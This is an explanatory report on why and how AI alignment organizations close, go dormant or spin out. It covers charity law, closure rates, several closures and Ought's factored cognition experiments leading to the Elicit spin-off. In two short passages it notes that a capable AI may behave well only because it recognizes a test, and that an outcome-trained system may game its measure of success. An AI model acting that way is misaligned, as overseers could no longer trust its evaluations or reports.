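# Closing or Spinning Out Alignment Organizations When a Research Direction Fails

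## What are the ways an alignment organization or research program can end?

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Large AI companies, universities, government institutes, and many small nonprofits do this research. Researchers still disagree about which methods will still work on very capable systems.

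Many of the small groups exist to pursue one research direction, a line of work based on a stated bet about how to make AI systems safe. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and directs, develops ways to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. *Orthogonal* announced the founding of a European nonprofit whose main agenda was QACI, a proposal for specifying an AI system's goal in formal mathematics.

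Division of labor explains part of this pattern, since independent groups tend to take up research that the leading AI companies leave alone. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, it wrote that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside those companies. A specific bet is also easier to pitch to donors than a general promise of good research, and it attracts staff who already believe in it. Since nobody knows which approach will work, it makes sense for the field to try many, even if each group tries only one.

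An organization can instead pursue several research bets at once. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) described the launch of one such nonprofit, Sequent, by researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, with a portfolio of bets they considered short of resources. An organization like this can drop one bet and keep working on the others, while a group with a single direction can lose its reason to exist when that direction fails.

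### Reasons and outcomes

It helps to distinguish the reason for an ending from its outcome. Here, a direction has failed when tests counted against it or when its own researchers judged it no longer worth their main effort. A direction has been overtaken when others, usually the large AI companies, seem likely to deliver the same thing anyway, though the direction itself may be sound.

The remaining two reasons may be unrelated to the research. A group can lose its funding while its work is going well, and the risk is high when one donor pays for most of the group. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. A host institution, such as a university or other larger organization,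 can also withdraw. Because the host employs the group's staff and controls its hiring and contracts, it can end a group that still has donors and ideas.

These reasons overlap, which makes official explanations hard to interpret. When a donor loses faith in a research direction and stops funding it, the group truthfully reports that it ran out of money. One rough check is to ask what the group would have done with two more years of funding. Money was probably the real reason if the group would have continued the same research, but probably not if the staff were already looking for something else to do.

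In a closure, an organization stops operating, whether or not its legal entity continues to exist. In dormancy, the legal entity remains but has little or no staff or activity. In a spin-out, a team, product or piece of intellectual property moves to a separate organization, as when the nonprofit Ought sold its intellectual property to the company that now runs Ought's product Elicit. In a pivot, the organization changes direction but keeps its name, its legal entity and usually some of its staff. A larger organization can also end one program and continue the rest.

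Research on ordinary nonprofits supports using more categories than "open" and "closed". In *Life, Death, and Zombies*, Searing (2020) studied eight small mental-health nonprofits in New York State, classifying four as living and four as dead from their tax records. Interviews showed that only one of the four presumed dead had simply closed. One was operating normally. Another was dormant, or what Searing calls a zombie, because it had never formally disbanded but no longer pursued its mission. The fourth had disbanded and re-formed as a new organization with the same people and a similar purpose. Eight cases from twenty invited organizations cannot give reliable rates, but they show how easily an outsider who sees only the filings can misjudge how an organization ended.

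An invented example shows how the reasons and outcomes combine. Plumbline is a group of nine researchers hosted by a US university. A small charity of the same name holds the donations and owns the software. The group is betting that a small, well-understood AI model can learn to veto the harmful actions of a much larger one. The staff have also built a useful tool for logging what AI systems do, and they run a summer school.

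| Reason | Closure | Dormancy | Spin-out | Pivot | One program ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction failed: large models keep getting past the veto | Staff publish the result; the charity gives away its money | Staff leave; the charity keeps a board and a bank account | The logging tool moves to a company | Staff start testing models for dangerous abilities | Veto research stops; the summer school goes on |
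| Direction overtaken: AI companies build better vetoes | Staff take jobs at the companies | The charity keeps old data online | The tool's makers form a supplier to the companies | Staff start auditing the companies' vetoes | Veto research stops; the school teaches the companies' methods |
| Money stopped: the one large donor leaves | Contracts run out | The charity waits for a new donor | Investors pay for the tool, and nobody pays for the research | Staff choose a subject that another donor likes | The summer school goes, to save the research |
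| Host withdrew: the university freezes hiring | The group shrinks until nobody is left | The charity survives without staff | The team moves to a new nonprofit | The group takes up a subject the department wants | The university keeps only the summer school |

Some combinations of outcome and reason are more likely than others, but all are plausible, so the outcome alone is weak evidence of the reason. For example, Apollo Research (2026) and Luthien both spun out into companies, and neither reported that its research had failed. Apollo, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior, left the charity that had housed it because demand for its work was growing. Luthien, a much younger nonprofit, became a company partly because a startup accelerator required a for-profit structure and partly because grants arrived too slowly.

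### Why a direction is hard to declare failed

Some nonprofits get a clear outcome. Two of the four organizations that Searing classed as dead or nearly so had worked on one specific law or regulation, and they disappeared or re-formed when that legislation failed or changed. Alignment research has no equivalent of a legislature's decision, which settles the matter on a known date.

One obstacle is that researchers do not agree on how to test whether a direction has failed. Most directions aim at AI systems more capable than any available, so experiments on current models provide only indirect evidence. A capable system may also behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit that wants safety guarantees fixed before deployment, argues that testing finds failures but "cannot establish that important classes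 of problems are absent". RESI has an interest in that argument, since its own approach is the alternative to testing, but the logic holds regardless. By the same reasoning, bad results on today's models do not strictly show that a method will fail on later ones.

Vague timelines are another obstacle. The *Orthogonal* statement forecast significant progress within "months to years", which is ambitious by the standards of the field but sets no date by which the forecast would have proved false. A group can spend one grant after another within such a window.

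It can also be hard to tell whether a disappointing result means "no" or "not yet". Suppose that after three years Plumbline's small model catches 70% of the harmful actions that the researchers plant as a test. The bet may have been wrong, or the model may have been a little too small or its training data poor, in which case the next version might reach 95%. Each explanation fits the result, and the last two would justify another grant. Even a proof of impossibility may not settle the question, since RESI expects that such a result "may show that a problem must be reformulated". This position is reasonable because an impossibility proof rests on assumptions, and dropping one of them sometimes makes the problem solvable, as has happened repeatedly in cryptography. But it also means that anyone who wants to continue a research direction can justify doing so even after the strongest negative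 result a theorist can produce.

Failure is also harder to judge when a direction was unlikely to work from the start. A direction with a one in ten chance of working can be worth funding if success would matter enough. Poor results are then the expected outcome, and they don't show that founding the group was a mistake. They do affect whether to continue, which depends on the current odds of success. The group's own researchers usually know the most about those odds, but their jobs depend on the answer. In practice, a direction tends to count as failed when those researchers say so, and if they never do, outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

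### Legal basics for charities, companies and grants

The rules below are those of the United States. Groups elsewhere work under different law, though the broad ideas are often similar.

A US research nonprofit is usually a 501(c)(3) organization, named after the section of the tax code that exempts charities from federal income tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires such an organization to dedicate its assets permanently to charitable or similar purposes. If it dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another such purpose or to a government for public use, according to the IRS's *Organizational test*. An IRS (2024) memorandum quotes the Treasury rule that an organization does not qualify if its assets would go to members or shareholders on dissolution. Plumbline's founders therefore cannot close the charity and divide its savings among themselves.

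Closing an organization properly takes work. A guide from the US housing department, HUD, lists what a dissolving charity must collect from the organization that will receive its property, including three years of financial reports and proof of tax exemption. Tax officials, the state department and the attorney general are also involved. Someone has to stay on to do this work after the research has stopped, which may be one reason some organizations go dormant instead.

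An organization that goes dormant without formally dissolving can lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202405011* (2024) describes a charity that had ended its operations and given away its remaining assets, but relied on an administrative dissolution by the state and declined to file formal articles of dissolution. The IRS held that the corporation still existed and revoked its exemption because it had carried out no charitable activity that year and planned none.

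A charity may sell what it owns, including software and other intellectual property, and a spin-out often depends on such a sale, but too low a price can endanger the charity's tax exemption. *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) distinguishes the ban on "private inurement" from the ban on "private benefit". Private inurement means that an insider, someone with control or influence over the charity, gains from its assets, and the ban on it is close to absolute. Private benefit covers gains by anyone, and the IRS tolerates it when it is incidental to the public good achieved. One hospital lost its exemption because it sold its building for less than fair market value to a company its own directors controlled.

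Fair market value is the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree with neither under compulsion, and the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* applies the same standard to the right to use property. The IRS can also tax the insider, instead of or as well as revoking the exemption. Suppose that Plumbline's logging tool is worth $1 million and the charity sells it for $400,000 to its director's new company:

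- The excess benefit is $600,000, and the first tax on the director is 25% of that, or $150,000.
- If nobody corrects the transaction in time, a further tax of 200% applies, or $1.2 million.
- A board member who knowingly approved the sale owes 10%, which here reaches the cap of $20,000.

Stricter rules apply to private foundations, which are charities funded by a limited number of sources. If a private foundation sells something to an insider, the sale is generally taxed even if the insider pays full price. A group funded by one donor therefore needs to know whether it is a private foundation before it plans a spin-out.

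The usual protection is an independent valuation and approval by board members who have no stake in the deal. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, and the new company paid the nonprofit that amount. Luthien didn't need a valuation because its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the company from the start. Valuation is probably hardest when a research direction has failed, because the research may have no other bidder and the same people are both buying and selling it.

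The buyer in these cases is often a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce this duty. The same law forbids a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a charity has to transfer its property another way, typically by selling it.

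Unlike an organization, a grant has an end date from the start. The federal definition, which FEMA quotes in its guidance, gives an award a planned end date and does not commit the agency beyond the budget period already approved. The Nebraska Department of Education (2025) warns recipients not to sign a three-year contract on a one-year grant, since the last two years would fall outside it. Private donors use similar terms. A sample agreement from the Dana Foundation (2024) runs between two fixed dates unless both sides agree in writing to extend it, and under a clause that Law Insider collected from several real agreements, the grantor has "no obligation" to give further support. A grant that ends because it is not renewed, with no further decision needed, has lapsed.

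A donor with no duty to renew a grant may still have to pay what it promised. According to the Council on Foundations' *Multi-Year Grants*, an unconditional grant over several years generally counts as a pledge, which many states treat as legally binding, and a court may also hold a donor to a promise on which the recipient has relied. Under a sample agreement from the Dyson Foundation (2019), the donor may ask for unspent funds back when the project period ends. A lapse in funding can therefore leave a group with salaries to pay, such as Plumbline, with very little money for winding down. Some donors make a final payment, called an exit grant, to give the recipient time to find other funding or close in good order.

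## How often do alignment organizations close, and what reasons do they give?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), the most useful count of the field, lists 70 organizations that do technical AI safety research, which includes alignment and related work such as AI security and tests for dangerous abilities. McAleese estimates that 67 were active in 2025, with the equivalent of about 604 full-time staff. The number of organizations had been growing by about 24% a year.

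The three inactive entries are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford; and a group at New York University under Sam Bowman. McAleese dates all three endings to 2024 and gives no reasons. MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy rather than closing, and McAleese also lists it, with a staff of five, in a separate table of non-technical organizations. That leaves two closures, both groups inside universities.

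### Why three in seventy is not a closure rate

Three in 70 is about 4%, but most of the listed groups have had little time to fail. Of the 69 groups in the published table, 44 are listed as founded in 2022 or later, including 20 in 2024 or 2025. A group that started in 2024 on a two-year grant would not yet have needed to renew it. The groups have existed for a combined total of roughly 280 years, so three endings is about 1% a year. That would be remarkably low for small grant-funded organizations, which is a reason to doubt the data.

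Closed groups are also easy to miss. McAleese told a reader that he found organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. This method works best for groups that still have a website and a team page. The list includes a group founded in 2000 but none that ended before 2024. Either no technical safety group closed before then, or the earlier closures left too little trace for a search to find. The list also omits Ought, the nonprofit that built Elicit.

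Readers corrected some of the omissions, but their corrections favored groups that were still operating, since a group that closed in 2021 would have no staff left to report that it was missing. One reader who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the list gave far too low a staff number for the center and left out many Chinese groups. Another reader named missing policy groups. Adding just five missed closures would raise the percentage from 4% to 11%.

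Dormant groups cause the opposite error because they can be mistaken for active ones. In March 2026, a public directory of the field still described Ought as a research lab. It also described the New York University group as doing research, two years after the date McAleese gives for the group's end. The count lists one staff member at *Orthogonal*, the European nonprofit with the formal-goal agenda, and a website can't show whether anyone at a group that small is still working on the research.

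A better method is to take a list from one date and check later what happened to every group on it. McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), can be used this way because it lists 21 technical groups by name. By 2025 he had marked three of them as closed (the same three as above), and a fourth, the two-person Encultured AI, had dropped off the list without explanation. Not counting MIRI as a closure, two or three of the 21 had ended within about three years, which is roughly 3% to 5% a year.

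Even that figure probably understates the risk for the smallest projects. In the 2022 count, 80 of the estimated 277 technical researchers were classed as "Other", which covered independent researchers, students and people in training programs. Their projects are the most likely to stop without notice, and they can't be traced by name in later lists. A few percent closing each year is a reasonable guess for groups established enough to have a name, but there is no good estimate for new and very small ones.

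The map of the field at AISafety.com includes a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, which its makers added because they saw value in being able to view them, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*. The graveyard is useful for finding the names of closed organizations, but less useful for estimating how often organizations close. The map has 16 categories, including blogs, podcasts and newsletters, so a raw total would count bloggers who stopped writing along with research groups that closed. The makers also ask users to tell them what to add or remove, so a project that ends quietly may not be reported for a long time.

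### Closures with a public account

Three organizations have publicly explained their closures in enough detail to examine, and all three gave lack of money as a reason. None of them appears in McAleese's 2025 tables.

Arkose, a field-building nonprofit that tried to bring more people into AI safety work, closed in 2025 for lack of funding. Its staff held one-on-one calls with experienced machine learning professionals, introduced them to the risks and the research, and pointed them to jobs and grants. They spoke with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. In the year before closing, they applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones. With little money left, they chose to close rather than change the program drastically in the hope of pleasing funders.

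The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, also closed in 2025. It had spent two years trying to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, made a public appeal when the group had 30 days left to find money. Kraus announced the closure in the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, and gave lack of funding as the reason. Kraus described the organization as "essentially closed for the foreseeable future" but added that new donations might still revive it.

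AI Safety Support helped people enter the field through career advice, health coaching, a newsletter and a legal home for small projects. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* dates its shutdown to July 2023, but the person running it announced an indefinite pause and said the Australian charity behind it would keep supporting other projects. The reasons given were burnout and lack of funds. By the next round of fundraising, its head no longer wanted to run it, so money alone would not have kept it open.

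One of the three organizations did advocacy and the other two did support work. None had a research direction that could fail, so none cited a failed research idea. Their experience illustrates how fragile small organizations are, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when an alignment method doesn't work. Coordinal, which built tools to speed up alignment research, is closer to the subject, but its difficulty was that AI companies were overtaking it.

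Funders can close too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants in AI safety since 2017, announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it was closing with about $3.7 million left. Its managers wanted to do other work, and the manager who wrote the announcement was also tired of the legal constraints that came with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many other funders had entered the field since 2017 and now covered the fund's original niche. The managers declined to pass the name to a new team because they thought the fund's record reflected the judgment of particular people. The closure was voluntary, like that of the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace for the field.

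An organization can also say in its closing notice that its work no longer looked promising enough. Alvea, a vaccine start-up with no connection to alignment research, tried several uses for its fast drug-development methods before it shut down. It reported that it had found no path that both suited the funding climate and was "sufficiently compelling to warrant forging ahead". Many organizations that close probably see both funding and prospects as reasons. None of the three AI organizations wrote anything similar about its program.

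Several things could explain why no alignment research group appears here with a notice of that kind. A group whose research direction fails may switch to another one instead of closing, especially if it still has good staff and money. It may also close more quietly, because a small research team can publish less and take other jobs, while a support organization needs to tell its users that the coaching or the newsletter is stopping. And people who write closing notices usually still believe in the work, so they naturally write about the missing money and not about the weaknesses of the idea. Arkose's staff remained "excited about other attempts at direct outreach", and the Center for AI Policy was still hoping for donors.

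### Did the money stop because the work was weak?

If three organizations say they ran out of money, donors' tastes, budgets and delays may be determining which groups survive. Or funders may have stopped paying because the results disappointed them, in which case "lack of funds" is a polite way to say that the work failed.

With two more years of funding, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy would clearly have continued the same work, but AI Safety Support would not have, at least under the same leadership. So the staff of the first two had not given up on their programs, though we can't tell from this whether the funders had good reasons for refusing.

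Arkose's own numbers fit either reading. Of its 311 participants, 52% gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those, or about 126 people, said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of participants had only one. People are also likely to rate a friendly conversation with an expert well just after having it. A skeptical funder would want to know how many participants had changed jobs or published safety research a year later. When a reader asked about this, Arkose replied that privacy made specific successes hard to share, though it did publish a chart of answers from a survey six months after the call. Funders may have found this evidence too weak, or they may never have examined it closely. Arkose's staff didn't know, because they "got very little feedback from funders, and frequently none at all". Their best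 guess was that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

The evidence for weak performance is strongest at the Center for AI Policy. A former employee later wrote that the group had hired too quickly, that some staff were in roles that didn't suit them, and that disagreements over strategy had contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The former employee had at first blamed funders' dislike of advocacy, but gave more weight to the group's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. This account is stronger evidence than the usual closing statement because it runs against the writer's interest and initial opinion.

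Even so, some of the Center for AI Policy's barriers were unrelated to its results. It had fewer donors to ask than a research group with the same management problems would have had. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that has more freedom to lobby than a 501(c)(3) charity but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations can't give to such groups, and the former employee roughly estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy.

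AI Safety Support is the clearest example of funding determining which organizations close. According to the EA Forum entry, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund had each given it $200,000 by July 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds had added $25,000. The Future Fund depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. AI Safety Support then ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. A private donor who could have paid for a year hesitated, assuming the fund was silent because it had doubts about the organization. A few days after announcing the pause, the head of AI Safety Support learned that the fund's silence was due to a shortage of money, and that it would already have rejected an application that fell below its normal standard. In a field with few large funders, this kind of error can spread easily because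 each donor treats the others' hesitation as information.

Funders have also admitted to limits in their own judgment. According to EA Funds, grantmakers rarely know an area deeply without many years of experience in it, so they find it hard to back promising ideas that others overlook. The manager who wrote the announcement found that some of the grants the fund was keenest on, such as those to individuals or companies or for work close to policy, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risk for the host. Over time, the manager became willing to consider a narrower range of grants. Applicants rejected for these reasons could easily have concluded that their work was at fault.

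A general shortage of money doesn't explain the two closures of 2025 well, since the field as a whole was growing quickly and funders were paying for other things. This suggests that funders were choosing between groups, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they chose based on results, type of work or legal convenience. Weak results seem to have contributed to the closure of the Center for AI Policy, and a funder's own cash shortage and slow communication seem to have contributed to that of AI Safety Support. The evidence doesn't settle why Arkose closed.

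Better records from funders would help settle such cases. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, expects philanthropic money to far exceed what existing organizations can use, and EA Funds intends it to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why. If the money arrives, fewer groups will close for lack of it, and a closure will be better evidence of how the work went. But reports on successful applications will not explain refusals, and each funder's reason for refusing is the evidence missing in Arkose's case.

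## Did Ought's research direction fail, and how did Elicit leave it?

Ought, a US nonprofit formed in 2016, published tests of its founding idea before most of its staff left to run a company. It therefore shows better than the closures above what an alignment group does when its method gives disappointing results.

### Factored cognition

Ought's founding idea was factored cognition. A group answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, splitting those again where necessary, and giving each piece to a worker who sees only that piece. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans explain that this differs from ordinary teamwork because each piece has to be self-contained, so that someone can solve it without knowing the larger task.

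Suppose the question is whether a 60-page report on a drug trial shows that the drug halves the risk of a stroke. One worker sees a single table and reports 30 strokes among 1,000 patients on the drug and 60 among 1,000 on a placebo. Another sees one paragraph and reports that the researchers assigned patients at random. A third sees a diagram and reports that 200 patients on the drug dropped out, against 20 on the placebo. The last worker sees only these three answers and concludes that the report doesn't establish the claim, because the difference between the groups could disappear if 30 of the 200 dropouts had unrecorded strokes.

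The answer is sound even though nobody read the whole report, but only because somebody thought to ask about dropouts. Without that question, the final answer would have been a confident yes, even with every worker doing their own step correctly.

Alignment researchers cared about this because Christiano had proposed a plan called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It starts with a weak AI system that behaves well, such as a model trained to imitate what a person does in ten minutes. Many copies then work together on a question too hard for one copy, and developers train a new model to imitate the whole group. Repeating the cycle should produce more and more capable systems, each built from steps people can understand.

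A reader's comment under the relay post distinguishes whether the system still behaves well as it grows from whether it can keep up with AI trained in other ways. Factored cognition is about the second question. If splitting up the work loses too much ability, developers will have strong reasons to use a different method, however safe this one is. Debate, a related plan in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, also depends on people being able to judge work they could not have done themselves.

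Language models could not do the workers' part in 2018, so Ought used people. Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought in 2019 and later co-founded Elicit, described the setup in Latent Space's interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. One person played the powerful AI and read a whole text. Another person, who could read much less, had to evaluate the first person's work.

### What the human experiments found

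From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns on 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require insight and working code. Each person had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone new to the problem. The volunteers solved four of the 40 problems.

A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about as long as one person would have needed. The time was unevenly spread, though, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain passed through 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. Turns went well when an earlier player had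 left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of problem. When a reader asked what this meant for factored cognition, Goldhaber replied that not much could be concluded, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the result. That seems right, and the relay was also a loose test of the idea, since the players worked in a line and could all see the original problem. Ought dropped the relay and in 2019 ran experiments with software called Mosaic, which showed each person one sub-question and hid the rest.

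Ought (2020) then reported a closer test, in which people judged arguments one step at a time. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A colleague added quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence shown. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

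The analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, which confirmed that they weren't relying on prior knowledge. With two layers of argument and the most favorable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, which is the right priority for supervising AI because approving a false argument is usually worse than rejecting a good one.

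However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. About seven people judged each step, and their estimates varied widely, so the result depended on how the researchers combined them and on how high a score a step needed to pass. The report gives three examples for the two-layer arguments:

| Estimate used for each step | Score needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
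|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| Fairly low (25th percentile) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have been correct 51% of the time, and the last two rows barely improve on that. The settings that worked gave a veto to the most skeptical judge. That may be a reasonable way to run such a system, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

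More seriously, two layers of argument did not clearly beat one. At the best settings for each, accuracy was 69% with two layers and 65% with one, even though some of the two-layer judges saw more text. Ought's hope that deeper arguments would eventually let people evaluate claims about whole collections of books depended on added layers helping.

At one middling setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. This is the dropout problem from the drug trial. The people writing rebuttals could use only quotes from the review, so they couldn't point out that something was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", while the details that showed they were adults were scattered across the review. Ought proposed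 letting people write rebuttals in their own words, which might well have helped, but it had not tried this.

Ought thought the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, and that larger arguments, more kinds of evidence and better instructions should improve it. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment was flawed because the same employee had written each claim and the argument for it, the employees knew what the experiment was for, and nobody had fixed the analysis in advance.

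The larger experiments never appeared. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results. Its only comment came later from the researcher Wei Dai, who asked whether this had been the last update and what it implied for alignment plans based on factored cognition. Nobody replied. Other researchers later tested debate, with similarly weak results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that people with limited access to a passage did not answer more accurately after reading arguments and counter-arguments about it. Ought had already turned to its product by then, so this finding cannot be why it stopped.

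### Why Ought built a product

Ought's *Updates* shows that after the 2020 report, the organization announced $3.8 million in donations, then began to focus on forecasting, and then introduced Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarizes their findings. According to Byun, the team decided at the start of 2021 to build a product.

The team gave several reasons. The simplest was that good language models had become available. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who started Ought, told Latent Space that if such models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments on them instead of on people. Byun added that both founders were product people at heart, and that building a product was more direct than publishing research, which has an effect only if someone else builds it into a product.

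*Ought's theory of change* (2022) also made an argument from alignment. A process-based AI system works through steps that people understand and supervise. Developers train an outcome-based system only on whether its final results look good. For questions such as long-range forecasts, there may be no result to check for years, so supervising the steps is the only option. A powerful system trained on outcomes may also learn to game the measure of success. The team expected whichever kind became established first to be hard to replace, especially if it was outcome-based, and concluded that someone had to push for process-based systems early.

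Elicit was supposed to do this by example. Stuhlmüller called it "our bet on the compositional approach" in *My notes for managees at Ought*, a test of whether software could break up a task like answering a scientific question from the literature. To meet the team's standard for success, Elicit had to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world. It also had to be a machine learning system that could grow while people supervised its process, which is a new form of factored cognition.

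A reader of *Ought's theory of change* asked whether the team should put less weight on commercial success and more on safe designs. Ought replied that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and would pursue one only as far as it served the mission. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit at the time.

Donors, not investors, paid for the change of direction. In 2020 the funder now called Coefficient Giving gave Ought $1,593,333 and described Ought's work as research on factored cognition, according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Longterm Wiki also lists a $5 million grant in May 2022 specifically for building Elicit. That grant was more than three times as large as the 2020 one, and it came before Elicit raised any venture capital.

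### The terms of the spin-off

Elicit announced in September 2023 that it had become an independent public benefit corporation. The Ought board's statement describes how the charity handled the sale.

Three directors, Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision, and none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. Nonprofit lawyers advised them, and they obtained an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Ought then sold the intellectual property to Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved to the new company. The charity held shares in Elicit, and the board argued that the value of this stake made the deal prudent for Ought on financial grounds alone. Elicit raised $9 million in a round led by the venture fund Fifty Years. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

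The directors were financially independent, but two of them were close to the research. Evans had worked on the experiments, and Christiano had proposed the plan the experiments were meant to test. That probably made them better judges of whether the sale served the mission, though they were not outsiders when judging whether the research had failed. The board's statement omits both the price and the size of Ought's stake, so donors cannot use it to check how good the deal was.

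Ought had enough assets to cover nearly two more years of spending at the same rate. In the financial year that ended in February 2023, it had ten employees, spent $3.1 million and held $5.9 million in assets, according to Cause IQ's *Ought*. The board's stated reason for spinning out Elicit was that a company could raise much more money than a charity to build the product.

The board expected Ought to operate minimally for the next few years and wrote that it "may resume activities" if Elicit returned profits to its investors. This is planned dormancy, and more hopeful than most, because the charity's shares in Elicit could pay for new research. But the board didn't commit to resuming, set a date, or say what Ought would work on. Shares in a young company can take a decade to produce returns, and may never produce any.

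Meanwhile Ought's public descriptions went out of date. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* gives a mission from the 2025 filing data that still describes Ought as "currently building Elicit", and in September 2026 Ought's website still invited donations for its work on AI alignment. ProPublica's *Ought Inc* shows total assets of $1.96 million in the filing for 2024. A directory could easily list Ought as an active lab on this evidence.

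### Failure or continuation?

One reading is that the direction failed and a product took its place. The human experiments gave weak results, the planned follow-ups did not appear, and the team worked mainly on software for literature reviews. Ought had funds for about two more years, so a shortage of money, which many closing organizations cite, doesn't explain the change. Its staff were using the funds to build Elicit rather than to run larger experiments on arguments.

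The team's later experience partly supports this reading. Before the spin-off, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool that displayed every step in a long chain of language model calls so that a person could inspect them. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Byun said that going through the steps in order was inefficient and didn't scale well. Other checks often worked better, such as testing whether the conclusions were consistent or how much they changed when the inputs changed. This was a retreat from the method of the film-review experiment, which relied on people checking each small step.

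The other reading is that the direction continued with better tools. The people in Ought's experiments were stand-ins for language models, and Ought no longer needed them once it had the models. Stuhlmüller said in 2024 that "in many ways, the approach is still the same". Founders have an interest in presenting a change of business as continuity, especially to people who gave them money for something else, but other evidence supports the claim. While still a nonprofit, Ought released a library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models, and it had made supervised decomposition a condition of Elicit's success well before the company existed.

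Elicit is better described as continuing Ought's engineering than its research, for which failure is the more accurate description. Ought set out to learn whether many small, checkable steps could match a system trained as a whole, on tasks too hard for the person checking. The human experiments left that question open. Elicit's sales can't answer it either, because a customer can be happy with a literature review whether or not the same approach would control an AI system much more capable than its users.

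The tests did not refute factored cognition. The researchers stopped making such tests their main work and published no explanation. Even a page in 2021 explaining that human experiments were too noisy and slow to settle the matter would have answered Wei Dai's question and helped other groups decide whether to continue the research.

Ought's other bet, on where the field would go, has done worse. In 2022 the team wrote that it was "up in the air" whether the most powerful systems would be mainly process-based or outcome-based. In the 2026 interview Stuhlmüller said that, on some level, all the models are outcome trained. He joked about the days when the team was "young and naive", although he still thought the original argument held up. So far the field has moved toward outcome-based systems, which Ought hoped to prevent. Most of the evidence for this trend came after the spin-off, so it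 doesn't explain that decision, but the trend does affect how much a process-based company can still achieve for alignment.

### How much of the alignment purpose remains?

Elicit has done well as a business. It had 200,000 monthly users at the time of the spin-off and reached $1 million in annual recurring revenue within four months of launching its paid product. In February 2025, when it had more than 400,000 monthly users, Elicit announced $22 million in new funding at a $100 million valuation. At that valuation, each percent of Elicit that Ought still owned would be worth about $1 million on paper. By October 2026 Elicit was advertising that over 5 million researchers trusted it, which is probably a running total rather than a monthly count.

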